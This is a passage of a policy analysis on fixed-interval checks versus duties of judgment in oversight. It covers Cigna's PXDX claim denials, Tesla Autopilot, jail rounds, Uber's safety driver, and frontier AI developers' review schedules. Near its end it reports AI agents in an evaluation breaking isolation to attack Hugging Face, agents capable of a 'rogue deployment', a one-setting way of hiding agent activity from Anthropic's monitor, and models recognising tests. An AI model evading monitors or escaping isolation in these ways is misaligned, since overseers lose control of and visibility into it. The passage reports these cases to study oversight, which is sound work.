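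The law's narrow scope probably accounts for most of the missing audits, because employers can easily declare a tool exempt, and doing so may be legal. Fear of lawsuits probably explains a smaller number, at employers that knew the law covered them. The city could test this by choosing 100 employers at random and asking each one which hiring tools it uses and how it weighs their scores. The city would need the power to demand answers, and the agency would have to do the kind of proactive work it has declined to take on.

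The law could avoid the need for the test by covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, as Wright and colleagues suggest. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and keeping all audits in one public place.

Both changes would help, but an employer could still stay silent and let others assume it had no tool. The city could close that gap by requiring every large employer to file a yearly declaration, even if it uses no hiring tools. A missing declaration would then prove a breach, which a missing audit currently can't, and a false declaration would be a clear violation that the agency could punish. The city has about 200,000 employers, so the rule would have to exempt small ones, preferably by a headcount that anyone can check.

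## Case reports: checks done on paper and duties enforced after harm

Because hiring audits are missing in New York City, outsiders can't tell whether anyone broke the law. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had ample records. Its doctors signed off on hundreds of thousands of denials, and the dispute is over whether they reviewed anything before signing.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

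Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. California's statute allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny care as medically unnecessary. The check is due whenever an insurer wants to deny a claim, rather than at fixed intervals.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated in 2023 with The Capitol Forum how Cigna handled this step for a list of cheap tests and treatments. According to internal documents and former employees, the system, called PXDX, worked like this:

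1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for each procedure.
2. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged those that didn't match.
3. Medical directors, who are doctors employed by Cigna, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.
4. The patient got a letter with a doctor's name on it, saying that the treatment wasn't medically necessary.

The documents showed that doctors issued over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

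One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. This would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, at five minutes per claim. Anyone who saw the totals could, without reading any patient's file, have asked how one doctor had managed it. Cigna saw them, because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

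Former executives said a denial used to cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor looked at it. For small claims, it was cheaper to pay. The review requirement had protected patients partly by being expensive. Once a review took a second, that protection was gone, although the legal duty hadn't changed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which wouldn't have covered the cost of a proper review.

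Patients' complaints were unlikely to expose this. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one who did, after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release of 27 July 2023, Cigna (2023) described PXDX as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna put the number at about 50 and said that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that the software only matches codes and "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence,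 or machine learning".

This defence is partly fair. Paying 94% of claims at once is good for patients and doctors, and matching codes is a sensible way to spot an unnecessary chemical peel. But the legal duty concerns the other 6%. Cigna says that medical directors review those claims, but doesn't say how long they take or what they look at.

### What the state inspectors saw

In the summer of 2022, months before the story appeared, Connecticut inspectors examined how Cigna reviewed claims in the state. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) covers 182 files from the last five months of 2020. The inspectors found four denials that missed a 15-day deadline, one document that lacked the proper wording on appeals, and two cases in which patients didn't have the access to clinical criteria that the law required. Cigna admitted the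 violations and paid $8,500.

Their only comment specific to PXDX was a request to move a paragraph containing a web link in its denial letters. They didn't mention how long the doctors had spent on anything.

This fits Bauer's argument that regulators end up enforcing procedure. But if the inspectors had asked how many denials each doctor signed per day, they would probably have had reason to look further.

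### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director and that PXDX had decided instead. Cigna replied that doctors used PXDX, so a medical director had made each decision.

The judge at the US District Court for the Eastern District of California didn't accept this. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) finds that the policy's plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

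At this stage a court has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their PXDX claims because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their cases, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits but let them try again. For now, a patient can challenge how Cigna made a decision without showing that the decision was wrong. That is unusual and useful, because proving that the outcome was wrong is normally the hardest part of enforcing a duty of judgment.

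In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the California plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent 3 million members. The trial is set for November 2027, nearly six years after the denials that brought the system to public attention.

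### California rewrites the duty

California's legislature passed SB 1120 in 2024, before the trial, and the law took effect at the start of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) acknowledges that existing law already allowed only a competent clinician to deny care. Its examples include a lawsuit against a different insurer, UnitedHealth, over another algorithm. The insurers' trade associations opposed the bill unless lawmakers removed the requirement that a clinician give final approval.

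The new wording is better than the old in two ways. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires the clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. A doctor who never opened the file would struggle to claim she had done this, and the insurer's computers can log whether she opened it. The law also covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its code-matching is too simple to count as AI.

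But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor who opened a file for four seconds could still say that she had considered it. Its time limits are all maximums, which prevent delay. An insurer has five business days to decide an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days when the treatment has already happened.

A minimum review time would be easy to game, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. A planted-error test would work better. The state could submit some claims that deserve payment but that the software is bound to flag, and count how many the doctors approve. SB 1120 gives regulators some of the powers they would need, such as inspecting the software and penalizing each failure to meet a requirement. It also requires insurers to review the tool's performance "periodically", without giving an interval.

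### Hands on the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. To enforce this, the car repeatedly checks for a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it detects none, it prompts the driver, and if the driver ignores enough prompts, it turns off automatic steering for the rest of the drive. The interval between checks varies with conditions, but the basic design is the same as in a fixed-interval check, with the machine recording a small act as a substitute for attention, which it can't record.

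A hand resting on the wheel, or a weight attached to it, passes this check wherever the driver is looking. In 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told a company to stop selling the "Autopilot Buddy", a device that clipped to the wheel and kept the prompts from appearing.

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. By 2022 it had detailed logs for 11 crashes. In nine, the car didn't prompt the driver until the last minute before the collision, and in four of those it didn't prompt at all during the final period of Autopilot use. So most of these drivers seem to have been passing the check until just before they crashed.

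NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers a much larger set of crashes and looks at how well the cars kept drivers engaged. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* gives the totals for three types:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
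| The car left the road where grip was poor | 145 |

The 211 crashes are the clearest evidence, because the group includes only crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA blamed a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, so drivers trusted it, and the checks on whether they were still watching were too weak for that level of trust.

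None of this shows that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Showing that would require comparing crashes per mile on similar roads, and a list of crashes leaves out the drivers who looked up in time.

### Did the recall work?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. Quartz reports that the company disagreed with the regulator but agreed to add controls and alerts. The remedy was a software update that, among other changes, enlarged the text of the attention warning on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved it higher on the screen.

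By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent rate for a recall, but it only counts cars that installed the update. Like the steering-wheel check, it doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road.

Within months, in April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also said in a letter that its preliminary analysis had found crashes of all three types in cars that already had the update.

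Testers at Consumer Reports covered the camera that watches the driver and rested one hand on the wheel. Quartz quotes them as saying that the car neither limited Autopilot nor warned them to pay attention. This is good evidence that the original loophole was still open. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because an update could cut crashes substantially and still leave 20 among two million cars. It is fair to conclude that the remedy didn't solve the problem, but the crash count can't show whether it helped.

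The recall came without a fine. The largest sanction so far came from a jury in Miami, which in August 2025 ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone when his car hit and killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, which said it would appeal. Tesla's general duty to sell a reasonably safe product covered the design of the system, which the prompts never did, but the jury did not enforce that duty until six years after the fatal crash.

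### Thirty-minute rounds in a Manhattan jail

A death in jail illustrates what a fixed-interval check can prove. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier awaiting trial for sex trafficking, died in a federal jail in Manhattan on 10 August 2019. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

Officers in Epstein's unit had to walk past the cells and look at the prisoners about every 30 minutes. They also had to count all the prisoners at set times during the night, and sign a form for each round and count. The forms for that night showed the rounds and counts as done. But according to the indictment of two officers that November, nobody did a round or a count between about 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m., when the two found Epstein. Video showed them at a desk about 15 feet from his cell, where they browsed the internet and, for around two hours, appeared to be asleep. Prosecutors counted more than 75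 false entries for the 30-minute rounds.

The two officers admitted in 2021 that they had knowingly filled in false forms. They did 100 hours of community service under an agreement with prosecutors, who then dropped the case. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported on the death in 2023 and found that other employees had also created false records. Prosecutors declined to charge them.

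The two officers received a light sanction, and it was for the lie rather than the death. But there was no real dispute that they had lied, because the form listed a specific act and time, and the video showed that the act hadn't happened.

Falsification can be proved only if someone else keeps an independent record of the same event. Here that record was the video, and the form would have proved nothing without it. The jail was lucky to have the video, since the Inspector General found that about half of its cameras weren't recording at the time, including most of those in Epstein's unit.

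The content of the signed claim also matters. A jail officer who signs for a 3 a.m. count claims to have done it at that time, and camera footage can contradict her. A Cigna doctor who signed claimed that a treatment wasn't medically necessary, which may well have been true even if she never looked at the case. For the hospital's triage tool, a form that reads "I reviewed 50 cases" is closer to Cigna's. If the nurse instead had to record each patient's last blood pressure, a supervisor could compare her entries with the charts. She might still copy the numbers without thinking, but she would have to open each file.

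The jail's psychologists had also told staff that Epstein needed a cellmate, but when his cellmate left on 9 August, nobody assigned another. No scheduled form would have revealed this, so somebody had to notice the change and act on it. It was the missed rounds that led to criminal charges, but the missing cellmate may have mattered more, because even perfectly kept rounds would have left Epstein alone for up to half an hour at a time.

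### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to stay alert, watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. She was not required to do anything at set times.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. A camera inside the car showed Vasquez repeatedly looking down, and her phone records showed that it had been streaming a television show. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

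It also found serious faults at Uber. The company hadn't properly assessed the risks, had no adequate measures against drivers becoming complacent, and had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Managers could have checked the recordings to see whether drivers were paying attention, but they rarely did.

A fixed-interval check might well have helped here. According to the police analysis, Vasquez looked down for about a third of the drive. One drive doesn't prove that this was her habit, but if it was, ten random frames from any of her shifts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one with her eyes down (1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.98). A glance at the car's display would look similar in a single frame, so a supervisor would have had to watch a few minutes of video, which still isn't much work. A driver who knew about the checks might have put her phone away, which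 would have been a good result.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which Arizona defines as "recklessly endangering another person with a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury", and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

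The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled. The phrase fits Vasquez imperfectly, because she broke a clear rule against using a phone and most people would think she deserved some punishment. But punishing her did little to fix the working conditions that make overseers stop paying attention even without a phone. Uber was better placed to change those conditions, but it was not held criminally liable.

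### Rite Aid and an old ban on unfairness

US law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress wrote those words decades before stores used facial recognition, but in December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, applied them to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of the technology.

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff when a customer resembled someone on a list of suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. According to the complaint, Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy before using it, filled its list with poor-quality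 images, and didn't track how often the alerts were wrong.

Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. It settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. A Reuters investigation had revealed the system in July 2020, by which time Rite Aid had switched it off.

No law had required Rite Aid to test its system every year, so the FTC could not punish it for missing a test. The general ban on unfair practices let the FTC argue that using an untested system on the public, and letting staff act on its alerts, was itself unfair.

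The settlement then turned the standard into a rule for one company. It barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. If the company later used any similar biometric system, it had to test the system before deployment and at least once every 12 months afterwards, and shut it down if it couldn't control the risks. In Kaplow's terms, the FTC decided what the law required after it knew what had gone wrong, then set those requirements in advance for Rite Aid's future conduct. The order doesn't bind other retailers, but their lawyers can use it as guidance.

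The enforcement was slow and mild. It came 11 years after the first cameras and three years after the last, and Rite Aid paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first breach of the ban. The FTC can fine a company that breaks an order, so the yearly tests had more force than the original duty. But Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025, before the five years were up, so nobody will find out whether it would have done the tests properly.

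### California against OpenAI

In the most recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

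California sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegation.

Words like "foreseeable" and "inadequate" will be hard to apply, because a judge would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and hardly anyone has run evaluations with so many capable agents. A dispute over a missed 15-day reporting deadline would be far easier to settle, but it wouldn't resolve the more important question of whether OpenAI should have run the evaluation that way. The court will at least have METR's outside account, written within weeks of the event. In the other cases, outsiders often had to reconstruct events years later.

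### When a human only adopts the score

The EU's highest court has considered a question similar to the one in the Cigna case. EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. A German bank refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, got only a general explanation, and complained to the data protection authority. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

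In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The rule still covers the score when a bank employee signs the refusal. Some New York City employers have relied on roughly the opposite view, that a tool is exempt because a human clicks something at the end.

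The judgment imposed no fine and sent the case back to a German court. It also leaves open how to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. If a bank follows the score in 99% of applications, its staff may be accepting it without review, or the score may be good. A court would learn more from how often staff noticed when the score was plainly wrong, for instance because SCHUFA had mixed up two people with the same name.

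### Why cases are a skewed sample

Cases become public when a check fails, somebody gets hurt or angry, and a reporter or regulator can get the records. An Inspector General doesn't write a report when a jail officer finds a prisoner in trouble on her 3 a.m. round, a safety driver brakes in time, or a claims doctor opens the file and pays. Case reports can therefore show that a kind of failure happens and how it works, but not how often.

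Case reports can also make one form of duty look worse than the other when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have the Monday clause, another 1,000 have a duty of effective oversight, and oversight collapses at 20 hospitals in each group. The first 20 have signed forms for reviews that never took place. Those failures are newsworthy and easy to prove, so perhaps 15 become public. The other 20 have few records that could be proved false, and only the five cases where a patient dies become public. A reader who counted the public cases would conclude that fixed-interval checks fail three times as often. Another reader, seeing a death in all five cases from the second group, would conclude that duties of judgment are enforced only after a tragedy. Both would be reading too much into how the cases became public.

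Hindsight adds to the problem. Uber's decision to remove the second person from the car looks reckless now that everyone knows the safety driver was watching television, but it would have looked like ordinary cost-cutting if there had been no crash.

Reports of near misses would be a better guide. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and many of those reports involve flights that landed safely. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical incidents to the state, which will produce a fuller list than newspapers can. But these laws usually won't require a report when an overseer catches a dangerous error before it does any harm, even though such cases would show a duty working.

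## Scheduled and open-ended review at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and several have published policies on when they run these tests. These policies show how fixed-interval checks and duties of judgment work when the system under review changes every few weeks.

### Reviews timed by computing power

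A developer can time its reviews by the calendar, by release, or by how much computing has gone into training. The first policies relied heavily on "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the computing, a training run that uses the same amount of computing as before has twice the effective compute. Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months. OpenAI's, from December 2023, called for them whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for them after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning.

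A trigger like this speeds up when progress does, and a calendar doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so that twice the rate of progress means 81-fold growth. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a trigger set at a factor of *m* comes due every 12 × ln *m* / ln *g* months:

| Review due when effective compute has grown | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
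|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's three-month limit would have come first in both columns, so it probably determined when most reviews happened. The effective-compute trigger is also hard to enforce, because outsiders can't measure effective compute. The developer has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved, and that estimate determines when its next review is due.

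### Three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The notice is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company said its teams had used the time to improve elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

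The explanation for doubling the interval is plausible, since a team with a close deadline will run the tests it already has. The timing still gives some reason for doubt, because the change came just after a missed deadline.

Anthropic admitted other faults in the same notice. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. These faults matter much more than the three-day delay, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, though Anthropic judged the risk to be low. An outsider checking only the dates could have caught the delay but not the other faults, which Anthropic found through its own review of the tests.

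### The intervals now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, promises a "Risk Report" every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Two events require an extra analysis in between:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.
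- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic makes both determinations, and the 30 days start only after it makes the second. California's deadline for reporting incidents poses the same difficulty because it runs from "discovering" one.

About once a year, Anthropic will also pay a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

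OpenAI's framework, last rewritten in 2025, ties evaluations mainly to deployments, such as the release of a new frontier model. Both this framework and Google DeepMind's 2026 framework are vague about outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes OpenAI as promising to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind as using external evaluations "as appropriate". It would be very hard to prove that a company had broken either promise.

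The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets firmer requirements. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. A signatory must reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

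The code waives that update if the model hasn't changed, if it is no riskier than a comparable model already judged safe, or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month. A developer that releases models quickly could use the last exception often, although each new model needs its own report. The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test models. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk controls and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

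A company that misses a date in its own policy doesn't necessarily break any law. Anthropic says it handles statutory duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its legal framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

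### Thirty releases between two audits

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted. At that pace, 52 × 4/7, or about 30, releases would fall between two annual audits. (If the first of the four came out on the first day of the seven weeks, only three gaps fit into that time, and the figure is about 22.)

This was probably an unusually busy autumn, and the releases weren't equally important. Zvi, in *AI #192*, notes that Gemini 4 Carbon came only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon and that the public couldn't use it yet. Hydrogen, which came out in November, is a small model, according to Zvi, in *AI #195*. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, which gives a more cautious estimate:

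| Time between reviews | Releases in between, at Google DeepMind's autumn pace | Major releases in between, at one every 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 15 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 7 | 0.8 |

At the autumn pace of one new model every 12 days, an annual audit would cover a developer's latest model for only about 3% of the year. At the slower pace, it would do so for about 30%. For the rest of the year, anyone using the audit to decide whether to trust the current model would be reading about an older one.

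Illinois's annual audit should work better for checking a developer's governance than for checking the behaviour of its models. A new model doesn't change who sits on the board or who can copy the model weights, so findings about those may hold for a year or more.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, build a proposal on this difference. They argue that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should state the assumptions behind it, and should lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds. They would also match the type of check to the speed of change:

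- periodic, in-depth assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture
- reviews triggered by major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident
- continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, such as a system's settings

Gomez and colleagues rank the same things in much the same order. They add that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date partly because outsiders keep inventing ways around its safeguards. So a certificate can become wrong even if the developer changes nothing, and reviews triggered only by new releases would miss that.

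Each audit finding needs its own expiry date. Suppose an audit makes ten findings, each resting on one assumption that independently has a 5% chance of failing in any month. After three months, any single finding has a 0.95^3 = 86% chance of still holding, but the chance that all ten hold is only 0.95^30 = 21%. A single certificate for the whole company would usually have lapsed by then, even though most of the findings behind it still held.

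As with other event triggers, the developer usually knows first that an assumption has failed and has a reason to call the change minor. Auditors could reduce this problem by choosing conditions that software can test, such as the exact model version, the tools the model may use, or the share of its activity that is monitored. A fixed end date would catch some of the changes that those conditions missed.

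Someone also has to decide what happens after a certificate lapses. If the developer must withdraw the model, it will dispute every assumption before the audit begins. If nothing happens, customers will get used to expired certificates. Setting a short deadline for reviewing the lapsed finding again seems a reasonable compromise, though it would require many more auditors than exist now.

### Four ways to time an outside review

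*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* looks at outside evaluators who get roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's own offices. It compares four ways to time their visits:

| Timing | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when the developer agrees | Easy to arrange, so good for trying out a new kind of review | The developer may invite evaluators only when it expects good news |
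| Periodic, for example every three months | Nobody has to argue that a review is due, and results are comparable over time | The date may miss the important change, and the developer can prepare for it |
| Event-based | Sends scarce evaluators where the risk has changed | Evaluators depend on the developer to report the event, which may already have done harm |
| Unannounced | Shows ordinary working conditions | Vetting, equipment and access are hard to arrange without notice |

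When evaluators can't be present all the time, the paper recommends periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events. It places less weight on surprise than the models of random inspection would suggest. One reason is that a developer can't give strangers access to its most sensitive systems as soon as they arrive. Another is that surprise adds little when the developer couldn't have altered what is under review even with notice.

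The paper recommends continuous access over all four. Evaluators who stay can look into a change when it happens and don't need a new contract after every incident. They learn how the company's systems fit together, and they can check later whether a repair still works. Continuous access should also make surprise checks easy, because an evaluator who already has a laptop and a pass can examine a different system every day without warning anyone.

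The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Their work would be open-ended, but the quarterly deadline would be fixed, so anyone could see if they missed it.

Other industries already have resident inspectors. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks.

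Hosting evaluators takes up a developer's staff time and exposes its trade secrets. It can also create legal risk. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing to host evaluators. Evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they watch. The paper suggests rotating them, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

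### Are the evaluators strong enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside reviewers continuous access in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar employee-like access soon afterwards. Anthropic's first outside team has six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. That seems right if they have to cover everything, but six people can still find serious faults in the parts they examine.

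Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars its external reviewers from having family, romantic or shared-housing ties to the company's staff, but doesn't mention friendship.

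The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, deterred only by bad publicity. METR's published work is some evidence against Gyges on closeness, because much of it is unfavourable to Anthropic.

### What METR found inside

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

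As part of that work, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its internal agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the software covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting changed the label and left the agent completely unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

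A scheduled check could easily have missed this. Someone filling in a weekly form on whether the monitor was running would have truthfully answered yes each time, and nobody could have put that setting on a checklist before knowing that it mattered. The evaluator found the problem because they were free to follow a suspicion. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure that would have applied if it hadn't.

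METR's second visit came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. They had planned to stay for two days but stayed for six, because they needed more data to answer questions that came up in early drafts of their report. Even so, they couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

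These visits are good evidence that skilled people with access find important problems. They don't show how much the evaluators missed, or whether a well-designed scheduled test would have found as much in the same three weeks. A developer could measure how much evaluators miss by planting a few known flaws in its monitoring and counting how many they find.

### On time, but not convincing

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the difference between the two forms of duty is clearest in these reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR later published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make.

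The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August, on schedule. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed its case that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In October, the METR team's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The team called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

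The report arrived within the promised interval and had sections on threats, evidence and safeguards, so a reviewer checking only dates and headings could have passed it. Anthropic's yearly check of procedural compliance wouldn't be designed to catch a weak argument either.

The October review also had limits. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and the review relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. The review appeared 97 days after 15 July, the date the report covered. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime, so the models reviewed were no longer its latest.

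Some models now suspect that a task is a test, so good behaviour in a scheduled test is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the August report that this suspicion may be more common than it believes.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

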